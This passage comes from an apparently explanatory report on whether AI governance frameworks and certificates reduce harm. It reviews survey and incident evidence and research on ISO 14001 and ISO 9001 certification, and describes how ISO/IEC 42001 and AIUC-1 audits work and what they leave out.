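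In April and May 2026, the audit firm Schellman commissioned a similar survey of 525 professionals at American companies with at least 500 employees. According to the headline of *The State of AI Governance 2026* (2026), 74% of enterprises say they are ready for an AI audit and "Only 27% Actually Are". The 27% are the respondents who described their own governance programme as fully mature, so the headline compares two self-assessments. Nobody audited the companies to check either figure.

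Only 57% of respondents said their organisation had a formal AI governance policy, so at least 17% must have believed they could pass an audit without one. They may have been overconfident, or they may have had different audits in mind, since there is no single "AI compliance audit". Respondents also credited governance with benefits such as greater internal efficiency (57%) and more customer trust (39%), but the benefits Schellman reports do not include fewer harmful errors.

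Schellman sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, and a gap between confidence and readiness gives companies a good reason to hire an auditor. The American Arbitration Association has a smaller interest of this kind, since its page *AI Governance at the AAA* promotes a course for company lawyers that draws on its research. These interests may explain the headlines, but they don't make the figures false.

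Researchers can avoid relying on self-assessment by reading what companies publish. According to Thomson Reuters, its foundation and UNESCO analyzed public information on nearly 3,000 companies and concluded that 72% conduct no AI impact assessments. This method has the opposite bias and can undercount assessments, because companies may keep theirs private. It also measures only whether companies do assessments, not whether the assessments help.

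### What incident records can show

No known study from 2025 or 2026 measures the harm done by AI at similar companies with and without a framework. The closest is an analysis of failures. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) examined 480 incidents between 2020 and 2026 from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, for signs that companies had taken the steps expected after release under the EU's AI Act, the NIST framework and European data-protection law.

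In 77.1% of incidents, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of the monitoring that the AI Act requires. But they relied on public reports, which may not mention a company's monitoring even where it exists, and their sample begins four years before the EU adopted the Act. They judged that companies complied at least partly with the Act's monitoring rule in 87.5% of the 24 incidents that companies caught through their own monitoring, compared with 5.3% of the 456 that outsiders discovered. This result is to some extent circular, because they judged compliance partly by how the incident came to light, so an incident that internal monitoring caught was likely to count as evidence of monitoring.

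Since every case in the sample is a failure, the analysis can't show whether companies that follow a framework have fewer of them. Simply counting incidents at each company wouldn't settle it either. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes up how much people use a system, how often it does harm and how readily people report the harm. In simple form,

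reports = uses × harms per use × share of harms reported

Suppose the complaint software handles a million complaints a year and wrongly buries one in 1,000. Customers report a tenth of those errors, so the vendor receives 100 reports. The vendor then adopts a framework that halves the errors and makes them easier to report, so customers now report 40% of them. Reports rise to 200, although the harm has fallen by half. A regulator who looked only at the reports would conclude that the framework had made things worse.

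### A test that would count

A framework could also make things worse. Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, argues that added layers of governance can spread authority so widely that nobody can intervene, but offers no data. A proper test needs a comparison group and must be able to detect harm as well as benefit.

A software company with 60 product teams could test a new bias review with a randomized trial. Suppose it wants every team to adopt the review but can train only 30 teams this year. It draws lots to decide which teams go first, so that the most careful ones don't all end up in the same group. Before the training and again a year later, outside testers examine every team's product without knowing which teams have adopted the review. For software that ranks complaints, they take serious complaints in clumsy English from real queues and count how many reach the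 top fifth. For each of the other products, they choose a suitable measure in advance so that nobody can pick a flattering one afterwards.

If the teams with the review improve from 50% to 70% on these tests, on average, while the teams still waiting improve from 50% to 60%, the company can credit the review with ten percentage points. The other ten would probably have come anyway, perhaps because the underlying models got better. Without the waiting teams, the company would have credited the review with all 20. The company also has to measure an outcome other than the procedure itself. If it counted completed reviews, the teams with the review would score higher by definition.

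Certificates are harder to test because a company can't certify a random half of itself and keep the halves separate. But if a large buyer required a certificate only for contracts above a certain value, it could test the products of vendors just above and just below that threshold. These vendors should be much alike apart from the certificate, as long as they don't split their contracts to stay under the threshold.

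These trials cost more than most toolmakers can afford, so Berman and colleagues want the field to share the work. They cite the What Works Clearinghouse, which the US Department of Education set up to judge studies of new curricula and teaching methods by a common standard. A cheaper start would be to repeat the lending exercise with real teams, as Simons and Broniatowski propose, and give half of them the same hard cases without the framework.

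## What certification did for quality and environmental performance

Certificates for quality and environmental management were not randomly assigned to factories either, but researchers have compared certified factories with uncertified ones for more than twenty years. Most of this research covers ISO 9001, the standard for quality management, and ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management. Both are management system standards, like ISO/IEC 42001, so these comparisons are the best available guide to what an AI certificate might achieve.

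ISO 14001 dates from 1996. A company that wants the certificate lists everything it does that affects the environment, such as its energy use and waste, and sets its own targets. It then trains staff, assigns duties, measures progress and corrects whatever went wrong. Outside auditors check that the company follows this process. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the standard doesn't require a particular level of performance, so a plant that pollutes heavily can hold the certificate if it follows the process.

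### Careful companies and certified companies

Suppose certified plants release 80 tonnes of a toxic chemical a year on average, and uncertified plants release 95. The certificate could be responsible for the 15 tonnes. But if the same plants released 85 and 100 tonnes in the year before any of them applied, both groups have cut 5 tonnes and the gap is as wide as it ever was. In general,

observed difference = effect of certification + difference that would have existed anyway

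Selection is the researchers' term for differences between certified and uncertified plants that would have existed without certification. It can make certification look more or less effective than it is. A clean plant may apply because it expects to pass easily, which exaggerates the benefit of certification. A heavily polluting plant may apply because its neighbours are angry, and a simple comparison would then hide any improvement that certification produced.

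Following the plants over several years controls for differences between them that stay constant, but not for differences in how fast they were already improving. A plant with an ambitious new manager may have begun to clean up well before it applied for certification. Some researchers therefore match each certified company with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and history. This can't account for traits that databases don't record, such as ambition.

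Researchers can also use statistical models to get around the problem. *The Promise of Different Types of Environmental Management Systems for Voluntary Governance* (2009) applies a two-stage model to an international survey of factories. The model first estimates how likely each factory is to adopt a system, then accounts for that likelihood when estimating the system's effect. Other researchers look for an instrument, an outside influence that pushes plants into certification but doesn't affect their pollution in any other way. Demand from foreign customers can serve as an instrument only if those customers don't also ask for cleaner production. Each method depends on an assumption that researchers can't fully test with the data, which is one reason competent researchers have reached different answers.

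The comparison group can also mislead. King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005), in *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, point out that plants adopt a management system privately but certify it publicly. A plant may run a good environmental system for years without paying an auditor to examine it. A study that compares plants only by certificate counts this plant as having no system, and so understates what the system does. King and colleagues used American government data on environmental practices to treat having a system and certifying it as separate decisions.

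### How a certificate can be informative and change nothing

King and colleagues also explain why a company would certify a system it already has. They start from the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, where buyers can't tell good cars from bad. Buyers therefore won't pay extra for a supposedly good car, so the owners of good cars stop selling them. A certificate might prevent this if it helps buyers identify good suppliers.

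For that they borrow a model from another economist, Michael Spence, who used the example of a college diploma. A diploma can help employers to find productive workers even if college taught them nothing, as long as it costs unproductive people more effort to get one. In the case of a certificate, the condition is

cost for a careful company < value of the certificate < cost for a careless company

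Suppose the certificate brings in contracts worth $50,000 in profit. A careful company, which already does most of what the standard requires, can get it for $30,000. A careless one would have to spend $80,000 on new procedures, so it doesn't apply. Buyers can then rely on the certificate to find careful suppliers, even though it changed nobody's behaviour.

But if a careless company can buy ready-made documents and pass for $40,000, it will apply too. Every supplier then holds the certificate, so buyers learn nothing from it and the careful company loses its advantage.

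Buyers need help even after choosing a supplier, because a careful supplier may get worse. King and colleagues give the example of Ford, which could not see whether the tyre maker Bridgestone-Firestone was keeping up its process controls. Quality management broke down at one plant during a strike, and the resulting faulty tyres cost both companies heavily. To protect Ford against this, a certificate would have had to keep suppliers careful as well as identify careful ones.

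### Good and bad implementers under one certificate

In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) tested whether ISO 14001 certificates reflect better environmental performance. They compared individual facilities, which reveals more than comparing whole companies because a company's clean plants can hide its dirty ones. Overall, certified and uncertified facilities did not differ significantly in environmental performance.

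They then looked at how well the certified facilities had put the standard into practice. High-quality implementers performed better than uncertified facilities, but low-quality implementers, which had invested little time or money in maintaining and updating their systems, showed no statistically significant difference.

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how both results can be true. If 40% of certified plants implement the standard well and pollute 20% less than similar uncertified plants, while the other 60% pollute just as much, the average difference is

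0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 0% = 8%

Pollution varies so much between plants that a study could easily fail to detect an 8% difference. The researchers would then report no significant difference, even though two in five plants were doing considerably better.

The finding doesn't establish that the standard works if a company takes it seriously, though that may be true, because facilities chose how much effort to make. The manager who keeps the environmental system up to date may also be the one who fixes leaks promptly, and would perhaps have fixed them without the standard. There is still a selection problem, but it now concerns why some plants certified conscientiously rather than why some plants certified at all.

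The finding is more troubling for buyers than for defenders of the standard, because conscientious and careless plants had all passed their audits and held the same certificate. A buyer with no other information could expect only the average performance of certified plants.

A Swedish study, *The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance*, also found no clear benefit. It compared 66 manufacturing firms that had a system based on ISO 14001 with 50 that did not, using 12 years of data on their environmental performance in six areas rather than managers' opinions. It accounted for improvements firms had made before adopting the system, so it was better than most studies at separating the system's effect from that of an ambitious manager. The differences between certified and uncertified firms were not statistically significant.

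The standard may still have had some effect. With groups of 66 and 50, a simple comparison could easily miss an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation, which many factory managers would welcome. But the result makes a large average benefit unlikely, at least among Swedish manufacturers, which already faced strict environmental law.

### A programme without sanctions

Responsible Care, the programme with the worst result, had no outside auditors. The American chemical industry's trade association set it up after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and the public lost much of its trust in chemical companies. The programme consisted of principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention. Companies had to sign up to remain members of the association, but they faced no explicit sanctions if they then did little.

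In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) compared members of the programme with other chemical companies and found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly. King and Lenox had seriously considered whether shared norms and peer pressure, the kind of forces DiMaggio and Powell described, would be enough to hold members to their promises. They concluded that opportunism can overcome those forces and that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions.

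Responsible Care probably didn't cause anyone to pollute more, and its members may have improved slowly for other reasons, such as having older plants. But if the programme had been very effective, its members should not have been improving more slowly than companies that hadn't joined. A customer who took the Responsible Care logo as a sign of faster progress would have been wrong on average.

### The favourable evidence

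The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash have made the best-known case for ISO 14001. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), they analysed more than 3,700 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act and found that facilities that joined ISO 14001 complied better with the law. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), they found that certified facilities also reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones.

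These results are hard to dismiss because the samples were far larger than the Swedish one, and because Potoski and Prakash controlled for each facility's past emissions and compliance. They also modelled the decision to certify, to separate the effect of certification from selection. The model could still be wrong, since no one can be sure it captures every reason to certify, but the studies that found no effect have the same weakness.

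The "weak sword" of the title is the outside audit. ISO 14001 requires one but doesn't require companies to publish the auditor's findings. Potoski and Prakash consider programmes stronger if they also require publication or punish offenders. They think even a weak sword can work, because a respected certificate is worth having and an audit makes it harder to get one without meeting the standard. Together with the failure of Responsible Care, this suggests that outside audits make a difference. The comparison is loose, though, because most companies chose ISO 14001, whereas the trade association imposed Responsible Care on all its members, including those with no interest in it.

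The benefit may also be concentrated among the plants with the highest releases. Nemati, Zheng and Hu (2016), in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms' Environmental Performance*, studied toxic releases from American factories that make transportation equipment. They used an instrumental variable to address selection into certification. Most studies estimate one average effect, but they estimated separate effects for plants with high and low releases. Certification significantly reduced releases among the top 10%. This makes sense, because a plant that releases very little has little left to cut. It is also another reason a study of the average plant might show no effect.

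The strongest study in favour of ISO 9001 is *Quality Management and Job Quality* by David Levine and Michael Toffel (2010). They matched companies in California that had adopted the standard with similar companies that had not, nearly 1,000 in all. Adopters were much more likely to stay in business. Among companies that survived, adopters' sales, employment and average pay grew faster. Injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

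None of these outcomes measures product quality. A buyer benefits from a supplier that stays in business, but the study doesn't show that the supplier's goods had fewer defects. Matching also has trouble with a common situation, in which a small manufacturer seeks the certificate because a large customer has promised it an order on that condition. The certificate then raises the manufacturer's sales by securing that order, whether or not the manufacturer runs its machines any differently.

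Other researchers survey managers, whose answers are harder to trust than official records. A project summary from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes a 2003 survey of plant managers in four industries, including car parts and plastics. The researchers sent out 3,198 questionnaires and received 617 replies, a response rate of about 19%. Managers who had spent a year setting up an environmental system may have been more likely to reply and to believe that it had worked.

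### Why the published record looks rosy

In *Adoption and outcomes of ISO 14001* (2017), Boiral, Guillaumie and colleagues tried to settle the matter with a systematic review, which searches for every relevant study and selects among them by fixed rules. They found 2,796 potentially relevant papers from 1996 to 2015 and discarded those that were off the subject, purely theoretical or not in peer-reviewed journals, which left 263. They rejected another 169 for poorly explained samples, methods or results and analysed the remaining 94.

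Boiral and colleagues warn that those 94 studies resemble each other so closely in aims and methods that they "tend to produce quite predictable and optimistic results", even though the selection rules excluded one-sided success stories. The studies also come from a few countries that don't represent the places where companies get certified.

Counting the favourable papers is therefore a poor way to judge whether the standard works. Ten similar surveys of environmental managers share the same bias, and an eleventh doesn't reduce it. The papers also measure different outcomes. One might report a better corporate image, another less waste and a third more committed employees. All three would count as benefits of ISO 14001, but only the reduction in waste is environmental. Boiral and colleagues note that after twenty years of trying, researchers have not agreed on how to measure environmental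 performance.

Olivier Boiral, the review's lead author, was already a prominent critic of how companies use ISO standards, so he may have been quick to notice optimism. The studies above are less uniform than his warning suggests, since Potoski and Prakash found a benefit and the Swedish study found none.

### What makes companies do the work

Aravind and Christmann's results suggest that implementation matters, so it helps to know why some companies implement a standard properly and others don't. Petra Christmann and Glen Taylor had already studied this in *Firm Self-Regulation through International Certifiable Standards* (2006), a survey of 172 companies in China that held certificates from the ISO 9000 family, which includes ISO 9001. These suppliers chose how fully to comply depending on what their customers wanted, how closely customers monitored them, and what sanctions they expected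 from customers if they fell short.

All 172 had certificates, so auditors had approved every one of them. What varied was the attention they got from the people who bought their goods. A rough inequality, which few managers would ever write down, captures the supplier's reasoning. It implements the standard properly if

C < B + p × L

where C is the cost of doing the work properly, B is what the company saves by doing so, p is the chance that a customer discovers a sham, and L is what the company would lose if that happened.

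Suppose proper implementation costs a supplier $100,000 a year and saves it $20,000 in scrapped parts. Its main customer is worth $1 million a year in profit and would leave if it discovered a sham. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected loss from a sham is $50,000. Together with the $20,000 saving, that makes proper implementation worth $70,000, which is less than it costs. If the customer visits the factory and the chance rises to 20%, the expected loss is $200,000 and the supplier does the work. But if the customer would keep buying even after discovering a sham, the loss L is zero and visits don't change the supplier's decision, which is roughly the problem Responsible Care had.

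Christmann and Taylor's evidence comes from a survey taken at one time, so it can't rule out that demanding customers chose suppliers that were already careful. If they did, the customers' monitoring didn't cause the good implementation.

Interviews help a little, because managers can describe what they were trying to achieve. *What Drives Substantive Versus Symbolic Implementation of ISO 14001* (Iatridis and Kesidou, 2016) draws on interviews with 45 certified companies in Greece during its economic crisis. The crisis had weakened the country's institutions, but the number of ISO 14001 certificates rose from 455 in 2009 to 1,025 in 2013. Iatridis and Kesidou call implementation symbolic if a company follows only some of the standard's steps, or produces evidence at the last minute to pass the annual audit.

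Some companies that sold mainly in Greece did the minimum because nobody at home would check. Others implemented the standard fully under the same weak pressure. Some of these wanted to sell abroad and needed to restore their reputation with foreign customers, while others wanted to cut costs and become more competitive at home. In terms of the inequality, the exporters faced a higher p and L, and the cost-cutters had found a larger B. Forty-five interviews can't show how common each type was, and managers are unlikely to tell a researcher that their certification is for show. But the accounts are consistent with the Chinese survey, and the contrast is more convincing because the companies all operated under the same national institutions.

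Boiral's own fieldwork at first seems to contradict this. In *Corporate Greening Through ISO 14001* (2007), he described certified companies where staff treated the standard as a ritual, and he found the ritual where employees had little involvement and outside pressure was intense. For a later article, in 2011, he drew on interviews with 189 managers and other employees about ISO 9001 and ISO 14001. Their complaints included too much paperwork, improvements that nobody followed up, and audits that lacked rigour. (Why auditors might prefer not to be rigorous is a subject in itself.)

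Whether outside pressure made companies take the standard seriously or turned it into a ritual most likely depended on what the outsiders wanted. A customer who requires a certificate but checks nothing else creates pressure only to get certified. The plant's managers assign one person to write the manual, and the other staff encounter it once a year when the auditor comes. The Chinese suppliers' customers monitored them and could punish them, which created pressure to follow the standard in practice. A survey question about whether "customers require ISO certification" would not distinguish between these two kinds of pressure, which may be why research on outside pressure has been so inconclusive.

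### How much of this applies to AI

No figure from these studies applies to AI. Knowing that a certificate cuts toxic releases at the dirtiest factories doesn't help us estimate how many biased rankings an AI management certificate might prevent. The reasons the results differed are more useful, though some apply to AI more than others.

The biggest obstacle to studying AI certificates in the same way is measuring outcomes. Potoski and Prakash could test ISO 14001 because American facilities must report certain releases to the government, whether or not they hold a certificate, and because the government keeps its own record of violations. Amounts of a given chemical can also be compared directly between plants. No government collects comparable figures from AI vendors. Even if one did, it would have to decide how many badly ranked complaints at a bank equal one wrongly ranked symptom at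 a clinic. For now, researchers studying AI certificates will have to rely largely on managers' opinions, which introduces bias.

AI products also change faster than factories. A filter that a plant installs after an audit will probably still be there in five years, but the vendor of the complaint-ranking software may replace the underlying model several times between annual audits. A 12-year study like the Swedish one would end long after people had stopped using the products it began with. Any benefit from the certificate would therefore have to come from practices that continue when the model changes, such as testing each new version on real complaints.

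Customer monitoring looks more promising. Manufacturers that bought from Chinese suppliers had to visit the factory or wait for bad parts to arrive. The bank can cheaply run its own badly written complaints through the software, so p could be much higher than it was for the Chinese suppliers. L depends on how easily the bank can switch vendors. If it has built its whole complaints department around one product, the vendor may reasonably expect it to stay.

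The bank also has to care. ISO 9001 has the advantage that defective parts directly harm the customer who receives them. Pollution mostly harms people who never bought anything from the factory, and the complaint software is closer to that case. The bank would notice an outage within minutes, but if the software buries complaints from people who write clumsy English, those people suffer and the bank may never hear about it, since their complaints are at the bottom of the queue. Christmann and Taylor found that suppliers respond to what customers want, and there is no reason to expect an AI vendor to respond to wishes its customer doesn't have. A regulator or a lawsuit could give the bank a reason to look.

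If Nemati and colleagues' result is typical, certification improves the worst performers most, but those companies are the least likely to volunteer for an AI certificate while it is new and expensive. Early holders will probably include a disproportionate number of careful vendors, whose safety will improve least. A bank can bring in careless vendors by requiring the certificate from every vendor, but a requirement alone also tends to produce manuals nobody reads. The bank would have to keep testing the software after certification and be willing to change vendors based on the results.

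## What ISO/IEC 42001 and newer AI certificates show and leave out

If the bank requires a certificate from every vendor, many will send one for ISO/IEC 42001. The auditor who approved the complaint software's vendor may have spent three weeks on the audit without entering a complaint into the software, because the standard requires the vendor, not the auditor, to test the AI.

### Drawing the boundary

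The scope statement on the certificate should list the legal entity and sites the auditors examined, as well as the products covered and the vendor's role. Aguardic's *ISO 42001 in the Wild* (2026), a guide from a company that sells AI policy software, describes three kinds of scope. A few certificates cover all of an organisation's AI, others cover a product line, and many cover only certain features of a product that also contains other AI, such as a tool that summarises documents. A vendor in the last group can truthfully tell customers that its AI is certified. Aguardic gives no counts, so "a few" and "many" are one vendor's impressions.

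MasterControl, which makes quality-management software for drug and device companies, gained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in July 2025. In January 2026 it launched an AI tool that analyses operating procedures, on a platform its technology chief described as "developed in alignment with ISO 42001 standards". Any company can say that about a product without an audit. The auditors who finished in July can't have examined the final version of a tool that came out six months later, though they may have examined the process that produced it. A customer would need the certificate's current scope statement to know whether it covers the tool.

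Customers also extend products themselves. If the bank writes its own instructions for the complaint software, or connects it to the bank's records, the vendor's certificate doesn't cover those additions, and the bank has to manage their risks.

### Choosing the risks and the controls

Within the scope, the vendor assesses the risks of its AI and its likely impact on individuals and society. It then chooses controls, 38 of which are listed in Annex A of the standard under nine objectives. KPMG's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (2026), a paper from the accounting firm's Swiss certification business, explains that the vendor must document every risk it identifies, link it to control objectives and include these in a Statement of Applicability. The statement lists which Annex A controls the vendor applies and which it excludes, with its reasons.

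The right to exclude controls is sensible, since a law firm that only uses AI it has bought has little use for a control on model design. But a company can also use that right to avoid controls it finds inconvenient. One Annex A control calls for a way for outsiders to report harm from the system. The complaint vendor might exclude it on the grounds that the bank, not the vendor, deals with the public. An auditor could find that reasonable, and people whose complaints went to the bottom of the queue would then have no way to tell the company that could fix the problem. The bank wouldn't learn of the exclusion from the certificate.

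The auditor can check that each listed risk has an owner, a score and a control, but noticing a risk that nobody listed is much harder. If the vendor listed data leaks, outages and bias by age and sex, but never thought of clumsy English, all its later paperwork can still be in order. An auditor who knows how language models fail might ask about it, which is one reason the competence requirements for auditors in ISO/IEC 42006 matter.

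### What the auditors do on their visits

Sigman (2025), who works for the certifier Schellman, describes the audit in *ISO 42001*. In Stage 1, which takes a day or two, the auditor reads policies and other documents to judge whether the management system is well designed and the company is ready for the full audit. The auditor has not yet checked whether staff follow the policies.

Stage 2 usually takes one to three weeks, depending on the scope. Auditors interview staff, watch processes and collect evidence that the system and its controls operate. According to Aguardic, they look for risk assessments that the company updates when a system changes, approval records for new model versions, reports on how the AI behaves in use, and tickets showing how staff handled real incidents. A common weakness is reviewing every code change but letting anyone edit the model's instructions, even though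 those edits can alter the product's behaviour just as much.

A company that decoupled its policy from its practice could well fail Stage 2. The vendor whose reviewer couldn't stop a release would have to explain a file full of concerns that colleagues overruled. Whether the auditor opens that file is partly luck, because auditors work from samples. Suppose the vendor made 40 releases in a year and ignored the reviewer in two of them. If the auditor picks ten releases at random, the chance that neither of the two is among them is

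30/40 × 29/39 ≈ 56%

so the vendor would more likely than not get through.

The other failure, in which people follow a procedure that doesn't work, is harder for an auditor to catch, even with an unlimited sample. The standard expects a company to define acceptable performance and measure against it, but lets the company choose the measures. The auditor would see the vendor's 94% score and the version it held back, but no results for complaints in clumsy English, because the vendor never tested any.

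Two vendors could also hold identical certificates after audits of quite different depth, because some auditors expect stronger technical evidence and others accept a file of procedures. According to Aguardic, a company can satisfy the standard with policies and procedures that staff follow, without any software that blocks bad outputs. Aguardic sells such software, so it has a reason to stress this, but the claim follows from what a management system standard is.

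If the auditors find nonconformities, meaning places where the company falls short of the standard, the company has to address them before it gets the certificate. The certificate lasts three years. The surveillance audits in the second and third years focus on the clauses about operation, performance evaluation and improvement, and cover only a sample of the Annex A controls. A full audit follows when the certificate expires.

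### What an outsider can check

A buyer can learn little about what is behind a certificate without the vendor's help. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (August 2026) examines how much anyone can establish from public evidence.

The study's headline concerns a crosswalk published by NIST, a table that matches items in its AI Risk Management Framework with related items in ISO/IEC 42001. Tesseract Academy reduced it to 281 pairs covering 72 of the framework's subcategories. In 202 of the pairs, the ISO item was guidance in Annex B, and in the other 79 it was a mandatory clause. None included a control from Annex A, even though a company must list those controls in its Statement of Applicability. The crosswalk also refers to the final draft of the standard, not the published edition.

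This is less serious than it sounds, because Annex B explains how to carry out the controls in Annex A and uses corresponding numbering, so a reader can usually match the two easily, as Tesseract Academy acknowledges. Final drafts of ISO standards also rarely change much before publication. The title overstates the case too, since other crosswalks exist, although their licences forbid people to build on them and only NIST's is in the public domain. Anyone buying compliance software that generates a Statement of Applicability from a company's NIST paperwork should ask where the vendor got its list of Annex A controls, since it must have come from somewhere else.

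ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, its standard for certifiers, about 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001. In between, certifiers could sell certificates although nobody had published specific rules for auditing AI management systems. ISO's publication dates confirm this gap, and the audit firm Sensiba separately confirms that ANAB, the American accreditor, granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024.

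From September 2024, ANAB could assess certifiers under the general rules for all management system audits, and it did, so Tesseract Academy goes too far when it describes even the accredited certificates as having "no scheme behind them". A certificate from the first nine months is more doubtful, because ANAB had not yet accredited anybody. Sigman recalls that one organisation claimed to be the first certified before the final draft of the standard was officially out. Anyone can issue an unaccredited certificate, and to a hurried purchasing manager it may look much the same as an accredited one.

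Tesseract Academy also searched the public register of UKAS, Britain's national accreditation body. None of the 9,278 records it collected contained the number 42001, although BSI had announced nine months earlier that UKAS had accredited it for the standard. BSI still advertises accreditation from UKAS, ANAB and the Dutch accreditor RvA, and nothing suggests that the claim is false. Most likely, the register's searchable data is out of date or incomplete. But a buyer who searched it to check on BSI would wrongly conclude that the accreditation didn't exist. The finding covers only the UKAS register, because ANAB's directory blocked the researchers' software and they didn't obtain the Dutch register.

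Tesseract Academy sells checks of suppliers' AI claims, so it benefits commercially when registers are poor, but its advice is still useful. It tells buyers to ask for the certificate number, the date the certifier was accredited for ISO/IEC 42001, and the Statement of Applicability or at least a list of the excluded controls. A certifier's accreditation for ISO 9001 or information security doesn't cover AI.

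### Why a certificate doesn't prove compliance with the EU AI Act

KPMG's paper says certification helps organisations to "meet compliance obligations such as the EU AI Act", but Sigman, whose firm also sells the certificate, says certification doesn't automatically guarantee compliance with any law.

ISO/IEC 42001 overlaps with Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to run a quality management system with written procedures, assigned responsibilities, data management and risk management. A certified company will already have done a fair amount of this. But Article 17 applies to every high-risk system the company puts on the EU market, including any it left out of the certificate's scope. It also covers legal duties such as reporting serious incidents to the authorities, which the company can't drop by giving a reason in a Statement of Applicability.

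The Act also makes demands of the product. Article 15, for example, requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness. A lender could have excellent procedures and a credit-scoring model that fails this requirement. (The Act lists software that judges whether people are creditworthy as high-risk. Software that ranks complaints at a bank probably isn't on the list, so the bank in our example may get no help from these articles.)

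Under a presumption of conformity, regulators presume that a company meets the legal requirements a standard covers. Only European standards whose references the European Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal provide this presumption. ISO and the IEC didn't write ISO/IEC 42001 for this purpose. Europe's standards bodies drafted a separate standard for Article 17, prEN 18286, and put it out for public comment in October 2025. A vendor that says its certificate gives it presumed conformity should be able to show the customer the standard's entry in the Official Journal.

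### Certificates that include tests

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched the AIUC-1 standard in 2025. The standard addresses the most obvious complaint about ISO/IEC 42001 by having someone outside the vendor test the AI. It certifies a particular AI agent, a system that can act on its own, for example by browsing the web, running code or making purchases. Its more than 50 controls cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society.

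*What is AIUC-1* (Sigman, 2026) describes a certification process that typically takes four to eight weeks. The vendor chooses which agents to submit. AIUC's staff look for gaps in the vendor's policies and safeguards, then help to fill them. Next, AIUC uses attacks and other tests to check the agents for made-up answers, leaked data, unsafe use of tools, harmful outputs and prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Finally, an outside audit firm such as Schellman reviews the evidence. The certificate lasts 12 months and requires new tests at least every three months to stay valid, according to *AIUC-1 Certification*, a page from Fin, a company that holds the certificate.

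Four rounds of tests a year suit AI much better than one yearly visit to look at procedures, but the tests can still miss the fault in the complaint software. Sigman doesn't name unfair treatment of some customers among the risks, though he says his list is incomplete. The software may also never be tested, since the standard doesn't define "AI agent". Lenny Zeltser, a security executive who has followed such schemes for years, points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the vendor therefore decides what counts as an agent and which one to certify. He adds that documents alone can satisfy some requirements on safety and society, which depend more on judgement.

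Zeltser is more concerned that AIUC does so many jobs. It writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells insurance to certified companies. It also tests fixes it helped make, whereas the general rules for management system certifiers forbid them to advise a client on the system they will audit. Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

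AIUC's founders reply that the insurance makes them careful, because they would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. How good this reply is depends on who pays the claims. AIUC has a financial reason to refuse a doubtful agent only if

s × p × L > F

where F is what AIUC earns from certifying and insuring the agent, p is the chance of a claim, L is the size of the claim, and s is the share of it that AIUC pays. Suppose it earns $50,000 from a customer whose agent has a 5% chance of causing a $2 million claim. The expected claim is $100,000. If AIUC pays all of it, certifying the agent is a bad deal. If it pays a tenth, its expected loss is $10,000 and it comes out $40,000 ahead.

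Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, reports in *AIUC-1 Explained* that AIUC launched with $15 million from investors. Eight $2 million claims would exceed that, so AIUC would probably need other insurers to carry much of the risk. Those insurers would have their own reason to check AIUC's work, but a buyer reassured by the founders' reply should still ask what share of each claim AIUC pays.

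### What KPMG's certificate covers

In 2026, KPMG LLP, the American firm, became the first of the four largest accounting firms to get an AIUC-1 certificate. KPMG AG, which wrote the paper on ISO/IEC 42001 and sells certification to that standard, is a Swiss company in the same network of independent firms. A headline about KPMG and AI certification could therefore refer to the American firm's certificate or the Swiss firm's service, and KPMG AG's clients can't assume that the American certificate covers the Swiss firm.

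The product is a single agent, aIQ Capture. According to CFO Dive, a news site for finance chiefs, the agent interviews KPMG professionals by voice and turns their expertise into material that colleagues can use in client work. KPMG both developed the agent and uses it. The certificate doesn't cover the firm's other AI tools, so a company that hires KPMG would have to ask which tools the KPMG team will use.

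KPMG reports that the agent went through more than 900 tests, with no critical or major vulnerabilities. That is real information about how the system behaves, which an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't offer. There may have been minor ones. Rare faults could also have escaped. If a fault appears at random in one conversation in 1,000, the chance that 900 tests all miss it is

0.999⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 41%

Testers who deliberately attack a system will find some faults much faster than random conversations would, but even 90,000 tests of the wrong kind would not reveal a fault the testers haven't thought of. Aisha Tahirkheli, who oversees responsible AI at the American firm, called the certificate "evidence of rigor" but said it doesn't remove the risks and that confidence depends on continued monitoring and testing.

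KPMG has also joined the consortium of companies that helps AIUC shape the standard. In KPMG's announcement, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani spoke of "opening the door to a broader assurance relationship" between the two. If that leads to KPMG auditing other companies for AIUC-1, KPMG would earn money from a standard it helps write and whose certificate it advertises. Nobody has shown that this affected the tests on aIQ Capture.

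### The accountants join in

In October 2026 the AICPA, which sets the criteria for SOC 2 reports, announced a joint certification with AIUC. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents, according to *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026). The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes it as SOC 2 and AIUC-1 combined. The schemes compare as follows.

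| Scheme | What the auditor examines | Does an outsider test the AI? | How often | Who earns from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's processes for managing AI | Not required | Yearly visits, full audit every three years | Certifiers, and accreditors through their fees |
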